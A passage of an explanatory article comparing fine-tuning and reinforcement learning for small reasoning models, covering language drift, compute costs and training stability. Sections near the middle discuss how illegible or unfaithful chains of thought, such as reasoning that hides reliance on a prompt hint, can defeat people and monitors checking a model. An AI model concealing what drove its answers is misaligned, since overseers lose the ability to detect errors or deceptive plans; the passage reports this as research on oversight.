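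Qwen's results fit the prediction that drift depends on how much a model has to discover. Before training, Qwen often gave a correct answer and then generated another question, which lowered its score. About two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma could solve very few problems at first and had to learn more about how to solve them.

The text was clumsy but readable. In one problem, a dog groomer charges $100 and offers a 30% discount. After RL, Llama wrote that the dog cost $100, subtracted the discount, and still gave the correct price for the grooming. In another problem, it wrote "2 - 25 = 23". A person can follow both solutions with a little effort, and Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift is milder than in some frontier models.

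The readers were chat models with about a billion parameters or fewer. They had probably seen many solutions in GSM8K's style, which the SFT models had just learned to copy, and this familiarity may also account for part of the difference. The experiment limited responses to 256 tokens, so it provides little evidence about reasoning that runs to thousands.

Mistral 7B fared worse in experiments by Zeng and colleagues, where its responses turned into gibberish during RL. Training by RL alone can therefore make a small model's text hard to read, but it does not always do so. The Qwen2.5 models, used in much of the research on small models, may be among the least affected because they already write usable solutions before RL.

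### Which faults a fine-tuned start removes

SFT is well suited to fixing missing summaries and poor layout. The examples show the model what a complete response looks like, and explaining an answer after giving it doesn't make the answer less likely to be correct, so later RL does little to discourage it. DeepSeek's results are consistent with this. After the first RL stage, the AlpacaEval score rose from 50.1% to 55.8%, while ArenaHard fell from 77.0% to 73.2%. Both stayed well above R1-Zero's scores, so most of the benefit of the cold start remained.

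Keeping to one language is harder, and DeepSeek didn't rely on SFT alone for it. During RL it added a language-consistency reward to the other rewards:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{total number of words}}$$

A response of 1,000 words with 50 in the wrong language gets a language reward of 0.95. A wrong answer lowers the total reward far more, so correctness usually dominates. But suppose all four rollouts in a group are correct and their language rewards are 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.7. Correctness then contributes nothing to the GRPO update. With the language reward, the advantages are about +0.82, +0.82, 0 and −1.63, so the update favours the consistent responses. The same happens when all four are wrong, so the model can learn consistency even from questions it can't solve. The language reward doesn't measure clarity, so nonsense written entirely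 in English would get full marks.

DeepSeek tested this language-consistency reward on its distilled 7B Qwen model. Language consistency declined steadily during RL without the reward, even though the model had started from SFT, but stayed stable when the reward was added. Accuracy with the reward was about the same in mathematics and slightly lower in programming. *DeepSeek-R1* describes this as a small loss of performance in exchange for text that people prefer.

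Sullivan and Koller see such losses as consistent with another of their proofs, that any fixed limit on drift also limits the reward a model can reach. But their definition of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. A model that always answered correctly would be infinitely far from human language by this measure, because people sometimes give wrong answers. They reply that on problems people can't solve, ordinary human reasoning leads to wrong answers, so a model that succeeds must reason differently or mean something different by the same words. Yet a new line of reasoning can still use plain language, so the proof doesn't show that readable reasoning has to be less accurate.

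The cold start and the language reward together did not make all of the model's output readable. When DeepSeek sampled solutions after the first RL stage for its second round of SFT, it found some of them "chaotic and difficult to read" and removed those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. Language mixing appeared again in the final RL stage, especially when the prompts were in several languages, and DeepSeek kept the language reward in that stage. The finished R1 may still reason and reply in English when a question is in a language other than English or Chinese.

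Li and colleagues found a similar decline in another group's RL run, which started from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model. They tested saved versions of the model on English problems. The share of responses that mixed languages rose from 25% at the start of RL to 66% after 400 steps, 86% after 1,200 and 100% after 1,800. Up to step 800, mixed responses scored higher than single-language ones, so GRPO would have reinforced mixing. At step 1,200 they scored slightly lower, but mixing continued to spread. The percentages are consistent with samples as small as 64 responses per version, so the details are uncertain, but the overall increase is large.

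### Teaching a small model to reason in another language

In *R3S*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a cold start more directly. They wanted small models to reason in the language of the question, and worked with French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model was weak in these languages, so they gave it a cold start by having Qwen3-8B answer English questions in each language and fine-tuning the small model on the answers that were correct and stayed in the requested language. All the RL methods they compared on this model then started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint.

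The table shows averages, in percent, over the five languages on a set of mathematics benchmarks. The SFT row comes from a separate run trained on answers from Qwen3-32B.

| Training of the 1.5B model | Reasoning in the question's language | Correct | Correct and in that language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond DeepSeek's | 19.3 | 31.2 | 3.5 |
| SFT only | 97.9 | 15.7 | 15.6 |
| Cold start, RL for correctness | 1.3 | 41.9 | 0.4 |
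| Cold start, RL with a small language bonus | 81.0 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
| Cold start, R3S | 99.9 | 36.2 | 36.1 |

The separate SFT run shows that imitation can teach a model to use the right language, though accuracy fell by half in this case. The cold start presumably had a similar effect on language, but RL for correctness then removed almost all of it, and the model went back to reasoning mostly in English, in which it solved more problems.

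A bonus of 0.1 for using the right language prevented this in four of the five languages. It failed completely in Korean, which isn't apparent from the average of 81.0%. R3S is stricter and gives a correct answer the full reward of 1 only if the response also has the right language and format and doesn't repeat itself. A wrong answer that meets those conditions gets 0.1, and anything else gets nothing. R3S also trains the model to translate questions. When every attempt in the target language fails, the model tries again with the opening of one of its own correct English solutions as a hint.

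Liu and colleagues also trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, which already wrote these languages better and had no additional cold start. After RL for correctness alone, both always reasoned in another language, but adding the small bonus was enough to bring them to 99.9% consistency. The 1.5B model may have needed its cold start before the bonus could work, since RL can only reinforce what a model sometimes writes, but they didn't test RL on it without one.

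Making text more readable in one respect can make it less readable in another. With the small bonus for language consistency, the 1.7B model's accuracy was 36.7%, and 30.7% of its responses to AIME problems contained repetition. When RL rewarded only correctness and the model reasoned in English, the figures were 48.1% and 3.8%. R3S raised accuracy to 47.4% and reduced repetition to 9.8%. Much of the apparent harm from consistency therefore came from the model's weakness in the target language, which training could repair.

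SFT can also deliberately teach a model to mix languages. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) describes training examples in which the teacher keeps names, quotations and key terms in Korean and writes the rest of its reasoning in English. Models trained on them usually did better than those trained to reason only in Korean or only in English. A developer who cares more about accuracy than about a uniform language might choose mixed-language examples for the cold start.

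### Who needs to read the reasoning

For most users, the final summary matters more than the reasoning before it. A student checking a solution needs the steps that justify the answer, preferably in one language, but can do without the model's abandoned attempts. A developer could leave the reasoning as RL shaped it and train only the summary to be clear. DeepSeek partly follows this approach in R1's final RL stage, where the reward model for helpfulness scores only the summary, to interfere less with the reasoning.

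People who check a model for errors or harmful intentions need to be able to read its reasoning. A wrong step may be visible there long before it affects the answer, and a plan to deceive the user may not appear anywhere else. DeepSeek's reward model for harmlessness evaluates the whole response, including the reasoning. If the model being trained wrote its reasoning in terms the reward model couldn't interpret, this check would lose much of its value.

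Some large models already produce text that is hard to read. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Jose, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, which found passages that look like nonsense inside otherwise sound reasoning. Removing these passages considerably lowered the models' performance, so they seem to help the models even though people can't read them. The models had been trained in different ways, so the study is poor evidence on whether a cold start would have made their reasoning more readable.

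Using another model as a checker doesn't fully solve the problem. Sullivan and Koller also tested how well separately trained copies of the same small model could interpret one another's solutions. For Llama and Gemma, the copies trained by RL did worse than those trained by SFT. Each RL run seems to have produced its own writing patterns, so a checker with the same training may still misinterpret the text.

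Legibility also depends on the reader's ability. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) extracted the hidden reasoning of several frontier models and gave it to other models as a hint. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, wrote the shortest reasoning and skipped many routine steps. Strong models could use almost all of this reasoning, but weak models could use only part of it. So a small student or monitor model may struggle with text that is clear to a stronger one.

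*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes to measure legibility by having a weaker model continue a partial solution. It also counts length, redundancy and backtracking against legibility. A cold start on long chains of thought could make a model less legible by these three measures, since it teaches the model to write at length and backtrack. DeepSeek's conversational style may make such text pleasant to read without making it easier to check.

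### Readable reasoning can still mislead

Reasoning is faithful if it describes what led the model to its answer. A readable explanation may be unfaithful. For example, a model might take its answer from a hint in the prompt, then write a tidy derivation that never mentions the hint. According to *TRACE* (2026), which cites earlier experiments, the chains of thought of RL-trained reasoning models disclosed the use of such hints only a minority of the time.

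SFT on readable solutions trains the model to reproduce text that looks like good reasoning, whether or not that text reflects how the model computes its answer. Later reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers doesn't check the explanation either. This strengthens DeepSeek's own warning about misplaced trust, because readers may mistake a first-person account with doubts and corrections for a record of the model's thinking.

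Researchers can partly test whether a model's reasoning is faithful by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. Sullivan and Koller replaced each solution with one of similar length written for a different question. The probability of the original answer fell in every model they tested, which shows that the answer depended on the content of the text. But this test can't detect omissions, because a model could rely on every step it wrote and also on a hint it never mentioned.

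## What reinforcement learning costs at 7 billion parameters and above

The second reason people give for fine-tuning first is that RL is expensive for models with about 7 billion parameters or more. A long RL run does cost far more than a typical round of SFT, but the cost depends more on the number of steps and the length of the responses than on the size of the model. SFT also saves more if someone else paid to train the model that wrote the examples.

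### Where the compute goes

Each RL step has three phases. The model first generates a batch of responses. It then processes them again to compute each token's probability, which GRPO uses to limit its updates. Finally, training adjusts the parameters. SFT needs only the last phase because its responses already exist.

Checking answers usually adds little time. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which describes Cantonese reasoning models with 8 and 30 billion parameters, computing the rewards took 0.003 hours over 150 steps. Running tests on code takes longer, and *DeepSeek-R1* describes running them alongside the other phases to hide the delay.

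Generation takes most of the time, although it involves the least arithmetic. A GPU (the chip that runs these models) can process all the tokens of a finished response at once during training, but it has to generate them one at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For each token, it reads every parameter from memory. A 7B model stored at 2 bytes per parameter takes up 14 GB, and NVIDIA's H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second. A single H100 therefore needs at least 4 milliseconds per token, or about half a minute for 8,000 tokens, however fast it can calculate. Generating many responses together produces many tokens per read, but much of the chip's computing capacity still goes unused.

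Hardware sits idle most near the end of a batch, while a few long responses finish. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, the 30B model averaged about 3,700 tokens per response, but some responses ran to the limit of 16,384 and accounted for most of the elapsed time. In a typical step, generation took 770 of 889 seconds for the 30B model and 373 of 462 seconds for the 8B model.

Memory is the other difficulty. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameter, its gradient (the direction in which to change it) and the optimizer's running averages. That comes to 24 GB for a 1.5B model and 112 GB for a 7B model. An A100 or H100 commonly has 80 GB, so one GPU can hold the training state of a model with up to about 5 billion parameters. This may be why people place the threshold near 7 billion, but SFT of all the parameters needs the same memory for its training state.

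RL then needs more memory. The copy that generates text takes another 14 GB, plus a cache that grows with every token of every unfinished response. If the algorithm penalises drift from a reference copy, that copy takes 14 GB more. PPO's second network can add another 112 GB. DeepSeek saves space by moving each model out of GPU memory when its phase ends. Such transfers take time, and *CantoneseLLM v2* reports that restarting the generation software and sending it the updated parameters took a noticeable share of the time.

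### A worked example

Generating or scoring a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO*, use these figures to arrive at 10 operations per parameter for each token in GRPO. For a model with *N* parameters,

$$C_{\text{SFT}} = 6N \times \text{tokens trained on}$$

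$$C_{\text{RL}} = (2 + 2 + 6)N \times \text{tokens generated}$$

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a 7B model on about as much data as DeepSeek used for its distilled models, which was 800,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens. Two passes through the data take

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^9) \times 2 \times 800{,}000 \times 5{,}355 \approx 3.6 \times 10^{20} \text{ operations}$$

Now suppose the developer trains the same model by RL on roughly the scale of R1-Zero, with 10,000 steps of 512 rollouts. If the rollouts average 8,000 tokens, which is an assumption, this takes

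$$10 \times (7 \times 10^9) \times 10{,}000 \times 512 \times 8{,}000 \approx 2.9 \times 10^{21} \text{ operations}$$

RL therefore takes about eight times as many operations as SFT. It uses only 1.7 times as many operations per token, but it processes almost five times as many tokens. Some versions of GRPO also score each response with the reference copy. *Staying in the Sweet Spot* (2025) includes this pass in its count, and including it here would raise the ratio to about 9.6. The formulas leave out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. Attention takes more operations per token as length grows, so the formulas underestimate the computation needed for long responses.

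The table shows the cost of RL as a multiple of the cost of the same SFT run. This ratio is proportional to the number of steps and the average response length.

| RL steps | 2,000 tokens per rollout | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 8 | 16 |

At 8,000 tokens per rollout, RL uses less compute than this SFT run until about step 1,250. Both methods need more compute as models grow, but the number of parameters cancels out, so the calculated ratio between them is the same for 1.5B, 7B and 32B models.

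A small cold start takes very little compute by comparison. Two passes over 5,000 examples of the same length take about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, as much as eight of these RL steps. A cold start that saved more than eight steps would reduce total compute, provided it didn't make the rollouts longer.

The gap between RL and SFT can be wider in GPU hours than in operations. Generation accounts for a fifth of RL's operations in this example, but it took 81% of the time in the 8B run in *CantoneseLLM v2*. If generation took the same share of the time in this example, and the other phases ran as efficiently as SFT, RL would take about 33 times as many GPU hours as SFT.

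*Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) reports an even wider gap. RL on a 7B model took 80 hours on four H100s, or 320 GPU hours, while SFT took about 5 hours on a single A100, an older chip. After training, the RL model took six times as long as the SFT model to answer the whole dataset, so much of the difference in training time probably came from longer responses. SFT would also take more GPU time if its examples were equally long.

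### Published costs

DeepSeek gives these figures for its own training, assuming a rental price of $2 per hour for an H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market.

| Stage | H800 GPU hours | Cost in US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | 202,000 |
| Creating the SFT data | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | 82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | 294,000 |

R1-Zero trained on 512 GPUs for about 198 hours, and R1 trained on the same number for about 80 hours. These figures exclude pretraining and earlier experiments with smaller models. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), R1-Zero's RL used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining its base model. But developers who download a base model don't pay for pretraining, so RL can account for most of their costs.

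*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists the costs of several smaller runs. One is a low-budget experiment in which Dang and Ngo (2025), like the developers of DeepScaleR, trained a distilled 1.5B model. Another is General-Reasoner, which applied RL to a 4B Qwen model on questions from many subjects. The table also includes the 8B runs of Khatri and colleagues, who developed the RL method ScaleRL.

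| Run | Parameters | Hardware | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dang and Ngo | 1.5B | A40 | 96 |
| DeepScaleR | 1.5B | A100 | 3,800 |
| General-Reasoner | 4B | H100 | 1,536 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 7B | H100 | 240 |
| ScaleRL, test runs | 8B | GB200 | up to 16,000 |
| ScaleRL, longest run | 8B | GB200 | 100,000 |

Model size explains little of this variation. The two 1.5B runs differ by a factor of 40 in GPU hours. Zeng and colleagues trained their 7B model for only about 100 steps, using a sixteenth of the GPU hours of the 1.5B DeepScaleR, though on faster chips. R1-Zero uses more than four times as many parameters per token as the model in ScaleRL's longest run, but the two runs took about the same number of GPU hours, with ScaleRL on newer hardware.

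*Open-Reasoner-Zero* gives no training times for its models, including the 32B one. By the formula above, a 32B model needs about 4.6 times as many operations as a 7B model for the same number of tokens, so the RL run in the example would take about 1.3 × 10²² operations with a 32B model.

Newer runs at 7B and 8B often take a few hundred GPU hours. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports 240 to 288 hours on H200s per run. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, the main RL stage took 1,697 GPU hours for its two models combined, about 1,223 of them for the 30B model. Continued pretraining, SFT and preference training together took 327 GPU hours.

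SFT can also use more compute than RL. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 17,205 H200 hours for SFT and 763 for the RL run behind the released model. That run lasted only 40 steps, whereas SFT went through many stages.

Converting hours to dollars adds more uncertainty. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* uses an April 2026 price of $2.49 per H100 hour. In June 2026, *Spotlight* (2026) found an average of $10.08 at three large cloud providers, or $2.87 for spot capacity, which the provider can take back at any time. The 7B run by Zeng and colleagues would cost about $600 at the lowest of these prices and $2,400 at the highest.

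Counting only the successful run also understates the compute a project uses. *CantoneseLLM v2* reports another 775 GPU hours of failed RL attempts. The study of human decisions used about 2,500 H100 hours for pilot and control runs, almost eight times as many as for its main 7B run.

### Who pays for the teacher

SFT looks especially cheap when the examples come from a commercial model. In *RubricEM* (2026), which trains models to do research tasks, generating the SFT examples cost an estimated $369 in fees, not counting the cost of training the commercial model. The main RL run used 10,368 H100-hours, worth about $26,000 at $2.49 an hour.

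DeepSeek-R1 took 147,000 GPU hours in total, almost 50% more than R1-Zero alone. That total includes 101,000 hours for R1-Zero, which supplied R1's cold-start examples, and 5,000 for creating the data. R1's own training took the other 41,000 hours, about 60% fewer than R1-Zero's, so starting with SFT seems to have reduced compute only if the earlier work is left out. The figures don't show how many hours R1 would have taken with examples from some other model.

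A developer who can download R1 doesn't need to count the hours spent training it, but a company building its first reasoning model without outside examples has to count them all. If a hundred small models learn from the same teacher, those 147,000 hours come to 1,470 per model, still more than many of the RL runs above took.

Counting the compute used to train the teacher matters in on-policy distillation too. As in the Thinking Machines experiment, Liu and colleagues used a GRPO-trained model to teach a fresh copy of its base model, and the copy matched it in mathematics with a fiftieth of the compute. That saving becomes useful when a developer wants to combine several skills. Liu and colleagues trained one specialist in mathematics and another in programming, then distilled both into one model. Including the specialists' training, this took 42% fewer operations than reaching the same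 accuracy by training one model on both subjects with GRPO. With ready-made teachers, however, on-policy distillation usually gave less accuracy per operation than GRPO, which conflicts with the large saving in GPU hours the Qwen team reported.

SFT on long reasoning also increases the compute needed for each later RL step. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math 7B on R1's solutions. RL then began with responses of about 5,000 tokens and later shortened them to about 3,700. A model whose responses began at 1,000 tokens would need a fifth as many operations for its first RL steps, although its responses would probably grow during RL.

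SFT also takes more compute when the examples are long. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compared distilled reasoning models with models trained to answer directly. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7B direct-answer model reached accuracy similar to a 3B reasoning model's with a fifth of the training compute. On open-ended tasks, the reasoning models generated about seven times as much text, but their accuracy was close to, and sometimes equal to, the best for their training compute.

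### Does fine-tuning first save compute overall?

A fair test would give SFT followed by RL the same total compute as RL alone, including the compute used to generate any new teacher examples. As of December 2026, no such experiment on long chains of thought had been found. Several studies come close, but each differs from this test in an important way.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, did hold total compute equal. They pretrained a model on artificial problems that take 2 to 10 operations to solve. They then divided a fixed compute budget between supervised training and RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, counting each RL token as 5/3 of a supervised token, as in the formulas above.

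On problems just beyond the pretraining range, giving RL 20% of the budget produced the best pass@1, and supervised training alone beat RL alone. On the hardest problems, giving RL a larger share worked better, but Zhang and colleagues still recommend using a modest part of the budget for supervised training first. The responses in their experiments were short, however, and the supervised stage was closer to extra pretraining than to a cold start.

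In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead held the number of passes through the data equal. They connected small Qwen and Gemma models to models that process DNA or RNA, then divided eight passes between SFT and RL. One to three passes of SFT followed by RL gave the best accuracy on unfamiliar problems. RL alone did worse, even though it must have used the most compute, since a pass of RL takes more than a pass of SFT. This result supports a brief round of SFT but probably overstates its value for mathematics, because the language models here also had to learn to use biological data in a form they had never received before.

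*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), a theoretical study by Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, helps explain why brief SFT can be useful. They analyse a simple classifier that earns a reward only if it makes *T* correct decisions in a row. If each decision is correct with probability *P*, the chance of a reward is *P*ᵀ. For six decisions, raising *P* from 0.5 to 0.8 increases that chance from 1.6% to 26%. SFT gives feedback on every decision, so it can shorten the slow period at the start of RL. They observed the same effect in a 1B language model on GSM8K. In their theory, the best split of compute between SFT and RL depends on the total budget and the quality of the examples, with a larger share going to RL when the examples contain more errors.

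Other studies compare runs with equal numbers of RL steps and don't count the compute used for SFT. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) trained an instruction-tuned 4B Qwen model for 500 RL steps on medical questions. The model scored 20.2 without further SFT and between 20.3 and 25.2 with it. SFT with the smallest learning rate gave the best result.

*Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) trained a 4B NVIDIA model for 300 RL steps from each of three starting points: no SFT, SFT on a stronger model's solutions, and fine-tuning based on written critiques. SFT on the solutions raised the reward during training, but performance on new tasks was no better than without SFT. The critique-based start matched the best result of the run without SFT in about 60 steps. SFT can therefore save four fifths of the RL steps or none, depending on the examples. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) also compares RL alone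 with SFT followed by RL, but it trains each until it stops improving, so it shows how well each can perform, not which needs less compute.

The best evidence of a compute saving at 7B comes from Limozin and colleagues. Their SFT run took 2.43 × 10¹⁹ operations and brought Qwen2.5-Math 7B to an average of 52.2% on six mathematics benchmarks. Fifty RL steps with a higher learning rate took another 1.20 × 10¹⁹ operations and raised the average to 55.6%. The full 500 steps reached 57.0%, only 1.4 points higher for about ten times as much RL.

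The version with 50 steps also did better than two methods that mix demonstrations into RL, using 45% and 59% fewer operations. With Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker base for mathematics, RL after SFT started at a training reward of about 60%, while the two mixed methods never passed 30%. Limozin and colleagues didn't include RL alone in these comparisons, and they didn't count the operations used to train R1 and have it write the examples.

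### What has made reinforcement learning cheaper

One of the simplest ways to reduce computation is to limit the length of responses early in training, as DeepScaleR does. In the worked example, keeping the average at 4,000 tokens for the first half of the steps would cut the operations by a quarter. A limit also shortens the wait for the longest response, but one that is too tight can cut off reasoning that would have reached the right answer. Khatri and colleagues instead made the model stop thinking and answer when it reached 12,288 tokens. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that has since added their results, notes that longer limits slow early progress but improve final performance, which supports starting with a short limit and extending it later.

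Adapters reduce training memory by keeping the original parameters fixed and training only a small set of added ones. The gradients and running averages then take up little space, so a 7B model needs little more than the 14 GB for its fixed parameters, plus working memory. Adapters save less time than memory because generation still takes about as long as before.

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* shows that small adapters can reproduce nearly all of the improvement from RL. GRPO raised a 1.5B Qwen model from 23.3% to 49.2% on MATH-500. An adapter with 8.7 million parameters, trained to imitate the resulting model, reached 49.5%, and one with only 688,000 reached 48.2%. These adapters learned from a model that RL had already trained, so the result doesn't show that RL could have found the same solution by training the adapter alone. But the paper also cites Tina, where RL with adapters matched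 ordinary RL at a fraction of the cost. Fesser and colleagues likewise found that small adapters were enough for RL, while SFT benefited from much larger ones.

Asynchronous generation reduces GPU idle time. Some GPUs generate responses continuously while others train, and the generators receive new parameters even in the middle of a response. Some tokens therefore come from a slightly older version of the model. Khatri and colleagues let the trainers get up to eight steps ahead of the generators. This reached similar final performance with less compute than generating a large batch and then training on it in several updates.

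They also looked for a way to predict whether a long run is worth paying for. In tests that took more than 400,000 GPU hours in total, they fitted the share of correct answers *R* after compute *C* with the curve

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

*R*₀ is the starting level, *A* the level that training approaches, *C*mid the compute needed to reach half the gain, and *B* the steepness. If *B* is 1, training reaches 80% of the gain at four times *C*mid and 90% at nine times. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU hours of the longest 8B run closely predicted the next 50,000. A developer can use such a curve to abandon a poor method early. Early scores alone can mislead, because some methods that led at first later fell behind. The fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU hours, which is more than many small projects use in total.

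A larger model can even reduce the compute RL needs. For a fixed compute budget, it allows fewer rollouts and updates, as Wilhelm (2026) points out in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, but it may learn more from each. Khatri and colleagues also trained a Llama 4 model that uses 17 billion parameters per token, and according to the survey, it matched the 8B model with a sixth of the RL compute. The larger model takes more compute to run afterwards, so this mainly helps developers who can accept that or who plan to distil it into a smaller one.

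## Does a fine-tuned start make later reinforcement learning steadier in small models?

SFT doesn't reliably make later RL steadier in small models, though many developers use it because they expect accuracy and response length to change more smoothly. In one study, two fine-tuned models got worse under a simple reward as their responses grew out of control. The experiments give stronger evidence that SFT on suitable examples often lets a small model learn more from RL and reach higher accuracy.

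### How reinforcement learning goes wrong

During RL, developers track the average reward, entropy and response length, and periodically test the model on problems outside the training set, because different failures show up in different measurements.

| Failure | What the curves show | Could SFT prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| No correct rollouts | Reward stays at zero | Often, by raising the success rate |
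| Entropy falls to near zero early | Rollouts become nearly identical and reward stops rising | Unclear |
| Entropy explodes | Reward drops as the text becomes more random | Possibly |
| Responses grow to the length limit | Length climbs, fewer responses finish and accuracy drops | Unlikely, and long examples may make it worse |
| Repetition | Length grows but accuracy doesn't | Partly, by showing the model how to finish |
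| Memorised answers or a flawed reward | Training reward rises but test accuracy doesn't | Sometimes |

SFT has the clearest role when a model never succeeds at a task. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that their 1.5B and 3B models solved no graph puzzles in 16 attempts, so they used 7B and 8B models for those experiments. SFT on worked solutions might have raised the smaller models' success rate enough for RL to begin.

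Partial credit is another remedy. *MiMo* (2025), Xiaomi's report on a 7B reasoning model, describes sorting the tests for each programming problem into groups by difficulty and rewarding the model for each group it passed. The International Olympiad in Informatics scores contestants in a similar way. Later in training, more and more problems became too easy, and the model solved them on every attempt. Removing these problems made the updates unstable, so the developers kept them in a pool and drew from it 10% of the time.

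SFT's effect on entropy is less clear. *DAPO* attributes part of the early fall to GRPO's limit on how much an unlikely token's probability can rise, and Xiaomi loosened that limit to keep its model exploring. SFT doesn't change the limit. It might teach the model more ways to continue, such as questioning a step, but copying one teacher might also make the rollouts more alike. Falling entropy isn't always a problem. In three identical runs in *InftyThink+*, entropy fell throughout while accuracy rose.

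A response that reaches the length limit before giving an answer receives no reward, however good its reasoning. SFT on long chains of thought may make this more likely, because the model's responses are already thousands of tokens long when RL begins.

### Why one 3B model improved and another stalled

RL can also stall without any sign of instability. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B the same way on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They trained each model with PPO for 250 steps, with four rollouts per puzzle.

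Qwen and Llama started at similarly low accuracy. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy, and Llama at about 30%.

To find out why, Gandhi and colleagues had a language model count four behaviors in the responses: checking a result, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backward from the target. Before RL, Qwen showed all four far more often than Llama did, so RL had few of these behaviors to reinforce in the 3B Llama. Even a 70B Llama model rarely backtracked, so size alone didn't close the gap.

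They then fine-tuned the models on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, had written to display chosen habits. After this SFT, they repeated the RL:

- With examples of all four habits, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Sets that showed backtracking, alone or with one other habit, also led to large improvements.
- With examples that showed the same habits but reached only wrong answers, Llama did just as well.
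- With an empty chain of thought, or one filled with placeholder tokens to the same length as the real examples, Llama stayed at about 30–35%.
- The empty chain also harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the habits it already had.

The benefit therefore came from the pattern of reasoning, not from correct answers or extra length. Examples with wrong answers could still help because RL later rewarded only successful attempts. When the examples contained all four habits, RL strengthened checking and backtracking, while the other two faded.

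These results support a cold start for a model that lacks such habits, but give little reason for one if the model already has them. Further pretraining on mathematical text selected for the same habits also brought Llama level with Qwen, so SFT wasn't the only way to teach them.

Countdown is a favourable test for SFT, though, because the task is mostly trying combinations and checking them, and the SFT examples came from the same puzzle. Llama's original run also levelled off without collapsing. So the experiment shows that SFT can raise what a small model gains from RL, but it gives little evidence about whether SFT makes RL steadier.

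### Long and short chains as a starting point

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, studied a larger cold start on Llama 3.1 8B. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote long chains of thought for the 7,500 training problems in the MATH dataset, and Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct wrote short ones. The researchers sampled between 32 and 256 candidate solutions per problem to vary the amount of data, and kept only the correct ones.

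SFT on long chains brought Llama above 70% on MATH-500, and accuracy was still rising after 3.5 billion tokens of training. With short chains, accuracy levelled off below 55%, and increasing the data from about 0.25 to 1.5 billion tokens added only about 3 points.

The researchers then trained these models with PPO, using four rollouts per problem and four passes through the problems. RL raised the long-chain models' scores on MATH-500 by more than 3 points but barely improved the short-chain models' scores. A likely explanation is that short solutions rarely include checking or backtracking, habits that Gandhi's group studied. But the two teachers differed in more than answer length, so length may not be the only cause.

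Long chains from different sources also gave different results. Yeo and colleagues built one set by leading an ordinary chat model through clarifying the problem, breaking it down, solving a step, reflecting and answering. OpenAI's o1-mini wrote the reflections. The other set came directly from QwQ. Each set had about 200,000 examples. The table shows accuracy in percent. TheoremQA tests the use of theorems from mathematics, science and finance, and the last column is a sample of 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions.

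| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on constructed chains | 48.2 | 2.9 | 21.0 | 18.1 |
| The same, then RL | 52.4 | 2.7 | 21.0 | 19.2 |
| SFT on distilled chains | 54.1 | 3.5 | 21.8 | 32.0 |
| The same, then RL | 59.4 | 4.0 | 25.2 | 34.6 |

The researchers conclude that RL significantly improves only the model fine-tuned on distilled chains. On MATH-500, however, the gains were similar, at 5.3 points for that model and 4.2 for the one fine-tuned on constructed chains. The difference was clearest on problems unlike those in training. On TheoremQA, the distilled-chain model gained 3.4 points and the constructed-chain model did not improve.

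Examples that Claude wrote to specification worked well on Countdown, so constructed reasoning can be a good start. A single puzzle may need only a few habits that are easy to write into examples, whereas mathematics also needs judgment about when to use them.

All of these RL runs used a reward that Yeo and colleagues designed to control response length, so the results don't show that a long-chain start is enough to keep RL steady.

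### Runaway length after fine-tuning

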